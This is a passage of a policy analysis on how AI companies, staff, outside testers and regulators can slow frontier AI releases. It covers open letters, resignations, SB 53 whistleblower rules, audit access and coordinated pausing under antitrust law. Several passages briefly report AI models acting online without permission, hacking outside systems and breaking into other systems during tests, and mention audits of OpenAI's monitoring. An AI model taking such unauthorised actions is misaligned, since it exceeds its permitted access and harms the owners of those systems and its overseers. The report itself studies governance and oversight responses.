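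A shorter delay would be better still. Three extra weeks would give a 3.3% chance of catching a fault. That chance is worth about $2 billion, and the delay would cost $1.5 billion. The company would come out about $470 million ahead, compared with $180 million for six weeks, because testing is most likely to catch a fault in the early weeks. Counting harm to people outside the company would justify a longer delay. Testers should report each week what they are still finding, so that managers can decide whether to extend or end the delay.

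The answer depends heavily on whether the delay loses revenue or only postpones it. The $3 billion figure is right if a rival's next model will make this one obsolete on a fixed date, because six weeks of sales are then lost. If the model would instead sell for six months whenever it launched, the company would receive the same $13 billion six weeks later. At 10% annual interest, that costs about $150 million. The delay would then need only a one in 400 chance of catching the fault to pay for itself, instead of one in 20. Sales staff who oppose a delay should have to say which case they are assuming.

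Delaying pre-training requires a different calculation. There is no finished model to test, so the benefit has to come from better security and training methods. The lost sales are also months away, and the company may make up some of the time in later stages.

Investors appeared to welcome Anthropic's delay. Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, and that the gain more than doubled by the close.

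But the size of the rise suggests that investors were reacting mostly to something else. The rise of $14.57 a share added about $260 billion to Anthropic's value. Six weeks of revenue at the third quarter's pace is less than $8 billion, so even if investors had changed their minds about whether those sales would happen at all, that would explain only a small part of the rise.

Other news could also have moved the shares. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown, but they could have made investors expect more valuable models or more trouble with governments. Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would bind competitors, including waiting periods before companies use new models to build stronger ones. The shares had been trading for less than two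 weeks and had risen about 17% on their first day, so big moves were not unusual.

To isolate the effect of caution on share prices, an analyst would need several delays by listed companies and would have to compare each company's share movement with its rivals' on the same day. OpenAI had not yet sold shares to the public when it slowed Astra in August, so there is no second share price to compare.

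## How staff and outside researchers can apply pressure

Staff who can't persuade their managers to delay a release can take the matter outside the company. Independent researchers have to work from outside. Between them, the two groups have four main options.

| Action | Who can take it | What it costs them | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint letter | Staff, former staff and academics | Little, if many people sign or the employer approves | Company policy or a government's agenda, seldom one release |
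| Resignation with stated reasons | Staff | Salary, unvested shares and access to inside information | Politicians' attention, and the company's ability to keep and recruit people |
| Protected report to a regulator | Staff, but in California not contractors or outside testers | Legal fees and possibly a career, even when the report is lawful | Whether the company obeys the law and its own published rules |
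| Publication of test results | Outside evaluators, academics and government institutes | Possibly early access to the next model | Safeguards and testing rules, occasionally a release date |

Pressure works if it changes a date, a rule or a budget. Press coverage can help bring about such a change, but it isn't enough by itself, because a company can wait for it to pass. To credit a letter or a resignation with a change, an observer has to know what the company planned beforehand and rule out other causes, such as an accident.

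The change also has to be specific enough to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised at least 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to safety work over several years. Senator Schatz's office (2024) published a letter from senators asking how the company was meeting its public safety commitments. OpenAI replied that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. Without yearly figures, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping the promise.

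### What the letters of 2023 and 2024 got

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, but Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company who did, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* Most of the people who could have ordered a pause had not signed, and no major company paused. In *Statement on the Open Letter on AI*, Watson, an early signatory, welcomed the public debate the letter had opened. The debate was a real effect, but it changed no date, rule or budget. Company leaders did support a later statement that warned of extinction and asked for no restrictions.

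*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked AI companies to give up agreements that banned criticism over risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed it, six of them anonymously, The Hill reported.

One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. His refusal put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI told staff in May 2024 that it would not cancel vested shares. The letter came out in June, so Kokotajlo's refusal and the news coverage deserve more credit for the change than the letter does.

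In September 2025 California met some of the signatories' remaining requests by passing SB 53, a law that bars AI developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. It does not explicitly protect public criticism. The law came 15 months after the letter and had other supporters, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

### Pacing the Frontier

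On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of frontier companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the text. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling how fast AI advances once it automates its own development.

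The statement had 1,134 signatories at its launch and 1,224 a day later. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within about a day. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the 1,134 launch signatories, 267 were anonymous, which suggests that some people saw a risk in signing even a statement their employer supported.

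By that evening the signatories made up about 9.8% of Anthropic's workforce, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, based on LinkedIn headcounts. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, about 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Pacing the Frontier was addressed to Washington and carried no threat, whereas the 2023 letter was addressed to people who could grant the request at once and would have lost the company if they refused.

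It also put little pressure on OpenAI, which had helped to shape the wording, according to comments by Altman that Axios reported. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The statement's most plausible effect is on what rivals expect of one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it to help establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such expectations can determine whether companies race or pace themselves when both outcomes are stable. But signing is easy, so it gives a rival little reason to believe that the signatory's company would slow down.

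Evidence of a direct effect on training is thin. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to growing concern, including the July statement. But Altman attributed OpenAI's pause to the breach, which would have been reason enough. The Trump administration did not quickly adopt the idea of slowing down. In early September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China would not.

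### The critics and the signatories' replies

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports three objections to the insiders' statement. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made the simplest one. He argued that the signatories included people who run AI companies, so "They could just stop." Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic had already answered this in his comment on the statement, writing, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

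Both are partly right. In Gan's model, when only one company nearly halts its research, it achieves about a quarter of what joint restraint would. The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic later made on their own partly support Sinofsky, though most lasted only weeks. No company alone can build a way to verify that its rivals have slowed down too.

The criticism of OpenAI's lobbying is harder to answer. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also reports OpenAI's reply that it is working on safeguards governments don't yet require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. That reply does not explain why OpenAI would oppose audits, one of the governance tools requested in the statement.

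Other critics suspected large companies of seeking rules that would keep smaller competitors out, and some signatories shared this worry. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposes regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulator. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power, and that a mechanism invented in a crisis would probably be worse than one designed early. The statement proposes no mechanism, so neither side can settle this until somebody drafts the rules. OpenAI also signed a letter that month, led by Microsoft, which argued that relying on a few closed models is dangerous.

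The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if US companies slowed down. The signatories gave different answers:

- Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had shown interest in working together on safety.
- Dean Ball of OpenAI thought that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.
- Dylan Moore, also at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

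They agree that any slowdown should be international, but Moore's condition would rule out the first move that other signatories might accept.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the statement was too soft. He objected to its reference to realising AI's potential, and would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. thezvi preferred Soares's version but expected that many people would not sign a statement with the word "stop" in it. Almost no company leaders signed the 2023 letter calling for an immediate pause, which supports that guess. Organisers have to decide whether to weaken a request to get influential people to sign it.

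### Resignations, dismissals and public dissent

Jacob Coxon signed Pacing the Frontier as an Anthropic employee. About six weeks later he resigned, writing on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff did not grasp what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they did not trust any rival to be as careful.

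Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares made his warning more believable, because he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. In Hubinger's personal judgment, the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade is more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported much of Coxon's account. Their support matters because they still worked at Anthropic and could see what Coxon had described.

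Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the difference largely to timing, because public opinion had since turned against new data centres. Lichtenberg also warns that a claim can spread because people keep seeing it repeated, so its reach is not evidence that it is true.

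Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former UK Treasury minister called for an international treaty. But neither company publicly linked a change in its training or release plans to the resignation. Coxon had told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but was worried about what it might do later. His warning therefore gave managers and regulators no particular failure to correct. Someone who can point to a skipped test or a missed threshold has a better chance of changing a release, though a confidential report may be the only legal way to disclose it.

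Senior staff can also dissent without leaving. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules, but the essay did not commit OpenAI to either. Two days later, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model much more powerful than Astra. The training had started on 28 August, before the essay appeared.

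OpenAI lost several senior safety staff in 2026. Axios names Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics; Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. People leave for many reasons, so these exits are weaker evidence of dissent than a resignation with stated reasons. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not slowed its work in August. If he is right, the prospect of losing staff can influence a company.

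Reorganisation can also weaken staff influence, but it is easy to misread. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that research leaders for each kind of risk report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) adds that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. Whether anyone in the team can stop a release matters more than whether the team still exists.

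Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also reports OpenAI's response that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

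EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that some of the fired researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered the app unapproved but said this was not the only reason for the firings. It has not described the information at issue, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right. The researchers fear that the firings have discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because other employees don't know exactly what is allowed either.

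### Reporting to a regulator under SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines by the computing power they use in training, and puts extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives staff two kinds of protection.

Any employee may report that the company has broken SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists examples, including a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, an unreported safety incident and a failure to follow the company's own published safety framework. The last is probably the most useful for someone worried about a rushed release, because an employee who reports that managers skipped a test required by the framework does not have to prove that disaster is likely. The company can rewrite its framework, but it must publish a justification for any material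 change.

Only "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken. That definition could include most people who work on safety or security, or only a small team, and a court may have to decide.

According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, the danger must also be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. An employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach could not have been sure it would qualify.

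A covered employee can report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, according to the text published by FindLaw. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list, so telling them would not by itself bring an employee under this protection. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

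Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. That can get a warning past a manager who wants to launch. But the law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify who sent it.

Retaliation is usually hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes somewhat easier for covered employees. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. A court can also block the retaliation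 while the case continues.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more, though Tech Policy Press expects long arguments over which remedies the law allows.

California's AI law gives no whistleblower protection to contractors and outside testers, although companies often use them to look for dangerous behaviour. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. Even a valid report may not lead to action, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

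New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's general whistleblower law already protects people, including contractors, who report a serious danger to public health or safety, with no threshold of 50 victims.

In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same terms in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with contractors included. Both were still proposals in August. Until a federal law passes, an employee should ask a lawyer which state's law applies before sending a report or copying documents.

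### Getting a test result noticed before launch

Outside testers have no such legal protection, so before testing starts they need to negotiate written terms on which version of the model they will get, how much they can use it, whether they can test it without safeguards, and what they may publish. The company can reasonably ask to remove trade secrets and instructions for attacks, but it should not be able to change the conclusions.

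The terms should also name the staff who may talk to the testers and the channels they may use. Whatever the truth of the dispute over the October dismissals, a written list would have left less room for disagreement about what the researchers were allowed to share. Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by whistleblower advocates, that Altman had called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea less than three weeks before the firings. In late October OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors.

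Whether a finding can affect the launch depends on when people learn of it. If the company takes 30 days to review a report and the launch is 14 days away, outsiders won't see the result until at least 16 days after the release. Testers can ask for a shorter review when a finding crosses an agreed threshold. They should also send serious results immediately to the person who approves the launch, with the failure rate, the steps to reproduce it and a date for a reply. They should delay publishing security flaws to give the company time to fix them before attackers can read about them.

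Testers should reserve time to check whether the company has fixed the problems they find. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks from 21 July testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR reported weaknesses in the older version it had examined. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the system in use, but METR had not evaluated that claim. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter citing reports that OpenAI may have limited the two groups' separate audit of the Hugging Face breach. A tester whose access is limited can at least publish what it asked to see and what the company refused.

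A tester that publishes its findings may lose access to the next model, and nothing fully prevents this. Several groups can publish together, which makes it harder for a company to single one out. Academics can test models already on sale without anyone's permission, though their results will usually come too late to affect anything before the next release. A government institute is harder to exclude, because a company that refuses it may face compulsory testing later.

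The UK's AI Security Institute had some success in August, when it reported that models had acted without permission online during its tests. Representative Casar's office published a letter to OpenAI that cited the institute's findings about GPT-5.6 Sol, along with an incident found by Irregular, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators. The letter only brought attention to the findings, but Anthropic then changed its rules by giving its outside testers stricter instructions. The institute's report was not the only cause of that change, since Anthropic had just disclosed break-ins by its own models.

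## Getting rival companies to slow down together

A whistleblower or an outside tester usually affects one company, and in Gan's model one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what joint restraint would. Company leaders have started to say they want joint restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that in September 2026 Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably when Amodei proposed pacing the industry. But the accord their companies signed that month sets no limit on speed, and US competition law may forbid them to agree on one privately.

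### What an agreement needs

An agreement to slow down needs four parts:

- a shared trigger, meaning a test result or event that obliges every company to stop
- a way to check that each company has stopped
- a consequence for a company that breaks the agreement
- a rule for restarting

Researchers can build the test that triggers a joint stop. It has to be more reliable than a test a company uses only for itself, because a single false alarm stops everyone. Suppose four companies each test three new models a year, all of them harmless, and each model has a 5% chance of wrongly failing. A company that stopped only for its own failures would have a 14% chance of stopping for a false alarm that year. If any failure stops all four companies, that chance rises to 46%. Requiring a model to fail a second, independent test with the same error rate before the companies stop would cut the chance to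 about 3%, but would also miss more dangerous models. If each test catches 80% of dangerous models, only 64% would fail both.

Companies also need a common scale for comparing models. In *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Kanchwala reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has urged rivals to adopt perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. Perplexity is easy to measure and gives a single number, but it depends on the text and on how the model divides words, so every company would have to use the same hidden sample and calculate it the same way. It also doesn't show whether a model would break into a computer system, so companies could use it to decide when to run danger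 tests but not to replace them.

Outside researchers can also check whether companies keep a promise to slow down. Amodei says the key step in verifying any such promise is to use embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An embedded evaluator could see when a training run starts, which model staff are using for research and whether anyone has skipped a test.

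The expected penalty for breaking the agreement has to exceed what a company gains by doing so. If evaluators would catch one breach in four, the penalty must be more than four times the gain. It can be a fine, damages under a contract or the loss of the agreement, since rivals who discover a breach can start racing again. The threat of a renewed race needs no setup, but it deters a company only while that company still has something to lose from a race.

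An agreement to pause together needs a rule for when companies may resume, which is easy to overlook. If each company may resume when its own model passes, a company whose model never failed can resume at once, and there is no joint pause. If everyone must wait until the failed model is fixed, the company that owns it decides when its rivals can resume. A workable rule would let an independent body end the pause once it understands the danger and each company has a safeguard against it.

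### Coordinated pausing in five steps

The most detailed published scheme comes from two researchers at GovAI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, written in 2023. Unlike the pause that year's open letter called for, their scheme stops work only when a test finds something dangerous:

1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws, manipulating people or helping to design biological weapons.
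2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and postpones planned runs. It also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any already on sale and holds back related research papers.
3. The developer warns its rivals directly, announces the result publicly, or tells a third party who passes the warning on. The rivals then pause their own similar work.
4. The developer isolates the model, strengthens its protection against theft, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
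5. The companies resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause. They want a high threshold, because pausing is intrusive, but not so high that a dangerous model passes. They also leave open which models count as similar. If similarity means a comparable amount of computing power, one model's failure would stop nearly every frontier project. If it means a comparable design, rivals may be unable to tell whether the rule covers them, because companies keep their designs secret.

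Some of the practical advice is useful even without an agreement. Companies should plan other uses for their computing power during a pause and avoid promising release dates. Participants also shouldn't publish the weights of frontier models, because they couldn't restrict access later.

The scheme also gives companies a reason not to test thoroughly for danger. A leader that finds a problem must stop work on the product it hopes to sell, and a follower may welcome the leader's bad result if its own model is different enough to escape the pause. An outside evaluator should therefore choose and run the tests. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that an AI company should pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but the question did not cover pausing after a rival's model fails. The same survey found little support for having companies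 examine each other's work.

The summer of 2026 was a rough test of whether rival companies would slow down together. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped some of its training, and Anthropic also suspended its riskier training tasks. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the breach had happened to it. At least one rival therefore responded to a public warning, but each company chose for itself what to stop and when to resume.

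### From public pressure to a legal duty

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, which differ in what makes a company pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses each version under US competition law.

| Version | What makes a company pause | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, with no promise to anyone | Low, because companies have agreed on nothing |
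| Pausing agreement | A contract among the companies, with a third party running the tests | Considerable, because rivals agree to limit what they develop and sell |
| Mutual auditor | Each company's separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause if one model fails | Uncertain, because the contracts together may work like an agreement among rivals |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation, backed by penalties | None from the pause itself, because the companies are obeying the law |

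Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start, but also the easiest for companies to abandon. A pausing agreement makes companies contractually liable for breaking it, but carries the most legal risk. Alaga and Schuett thought a mutual auditor might avoid some of that risk. Felstead is less sure, because one company's failed test would still limit another company's output. The companies would have a better defence if the auditor used objective tests and had no discretion over the result.

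A conditional commitment, in which a company publicly promises to slow down if its rivals do, is harder to classify legally. One such promise is not an agreement, but a court might treat several matching promises as an implied agreement.

### When competition law forbids a delay

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal per se, without considering the companies' justifications. Two companies that agree to hold back their next models are restricting output, so a sincere safety motive might not be a defense.

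Judges sometimes make exceptions for unfamiliar arrangements, or for industries that could not offer a product without some joint restraint. Felstead gives the example of college sports, where teams cannot play each other without common rules. AI companies could argue that a safety pause is equally unfamiliar to the courts. They would have a harder time arguing that they need a pause to sell AI models, because they already sell them without one.

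Most safety cooperation is much less risky. Felstead's analysis suggests roughly this order:

| What rivals do together | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Test each other's public models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 | Probably lawful |
| Share incident reports, test methods and safety techniques | Probably lawful if they leave out commercial plans |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Less certain, because access can reveal products and launch dates |
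| Agree to delay training or release | May be illegal per se |
| Agree on a minimum price to pay for safety work | Illegal per se |
| Divide up customers so that neither has to hurry | Illegal per se |

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could decide by itself to stop competing, but helping requires the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement could count as an agreement to restrict output.

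Legal uncertainty can delay cooperation between rivals even when it is probably lawful. The legal forum Just Security describes researchers who find a flaw that probably affects other companies' models but can't warn their counterparts until lawyers have examined the facts. The law is too unclear for the lawyers to give general permission. Researchers can reduce the delay by asking lawyers, before an emergency, to approve a short list of what they may send (for example, the type of attack, the steps to reproduce it and a suggested fix) and what they may not (prices, customers, launch dates). They could then warn a rival the same day.

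The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some further protection. Courts must judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and if the companies have notified the government of their venture, anyone who wins a lawsuit over it can be limited to actual damages rather than triple damages. Joint work on safety tests would probably qualify, but a joint pause probably would not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product.

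### What an exemption would change

The government could give companies that slow down together different degrees of legal protection. The weakest is a review in which companies ask the Department of Justice to assess a plan in advance. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it does, or that it won't state its intentions. Even if it says it doesn't intend to sue, it can still do so later. Felstead suggests that companies may have avoided asking because the department might decline to state its intentions, leaving them more uncertain and afraid of an investigation.

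The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, could also publish guidance. They withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, replied that the new guidelines should include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Guidance would reassure companies about how the agencies would act, but customers could still sue.

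Companies that try to slow down together risk being sued. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported on 21 September, little more than a week after Amodei's essay, that a new lawsuit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. An accusation is not evidence of an agreement, but plaintiffs in such cases can quote each public endorsement of a rival's proposal.

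Only Congress can reliably block private lawsuits. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill modelled on a 2015 exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. It would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" to prevent, investigate or reduce a frontier model risk. This wording plainly covers a warning to rivals, but it may not cover a promise to stop work after receiving one. For pauses, Felstead suggests amending the research act to let companies adopt restrictions that are tied to a specific danger, transparent, temporary and open to review. The Defense Production Act also lets a president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and it gives participants a legal defence.

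AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase means using rules to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted companies were sincere in asking for safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves.

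Ferguson has a point, because companies that obey a legal duty to pause need no antitrust exemption. The two requests make sense together only if companies expect the law to come too late. Others doubt that companies would need a broad exemption even then. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more collective safety work than the debate suggests. He is probably right about sharing tests and warnings, but a binding promise to delay is a harder legal case, and it is the measure that would slow a race.

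### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. They accepted four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

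- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts

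The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord covers training as well as release, which makes it better than rules that apply only to finished products. Outside audits of every signatory would also help check compliance with an agreement on speed.

Under the accord, no test result obliges the companies to stop together, and there are no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The auditors report to each company's own board, so a rival might never learn that a company had failed an audit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint at moderate levels of danger lasts only if rivals discover a breach quickly.

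On the same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory. That left the accord without a law to back it, though it leaves room for later ones. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility". Also that day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal controls and a checking team would not have been enough in that case, because executives did not act on the warnings they had. The board committee might have helped if the warnings had reached it.

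### Anthropic's clock and OpenAI's thresholds

Amodei's proposals became more demanding during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system like the one for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a set level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. In September, he also proposed embedded evaluators and limits on the rate of progress, and acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

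*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace progress at the frontier and put a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models, which build better ones still, with less and less human direction. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

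Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, relays Reuters' observation that this is far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to require. The trial is separate from the six-week delay to pre-training that Anthropic announced the same day. The trial carries little risk under competition law because no rival has to agree to it.

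A fixed wait has more effect as AI research gets faster. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every six months and can't begin the next until the wait is over. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8%, and a 90-day wait by about half. If AI shortens the work to two months, the 90-day wait makes each cycle two and a half times as long as it would be without the wait. However capable the models become, a company can't complete more than four cycles a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait. The real slowdown would be smaller at first, because staff could keep working with the previous model.

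Because the rule applies only to "much stronger" models, a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Lawmakers could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that completed a wait, so that small improvements add up. Someone would also have to monitor how staff use the new model during the wait, and embedded evaluators would be well suited to this.

Later the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose that the limits evolve and that companies be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way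 of saying there are no limits".

That criticism is fair insofar as the companies can change the limits themselves. The rule about thresholds is more promising because, like Alaga and Schuett's scheme, it combines a trigger with a condition for restarting. It would constrain the companies once somebody set fixed numbers and gave an outsider the power to decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

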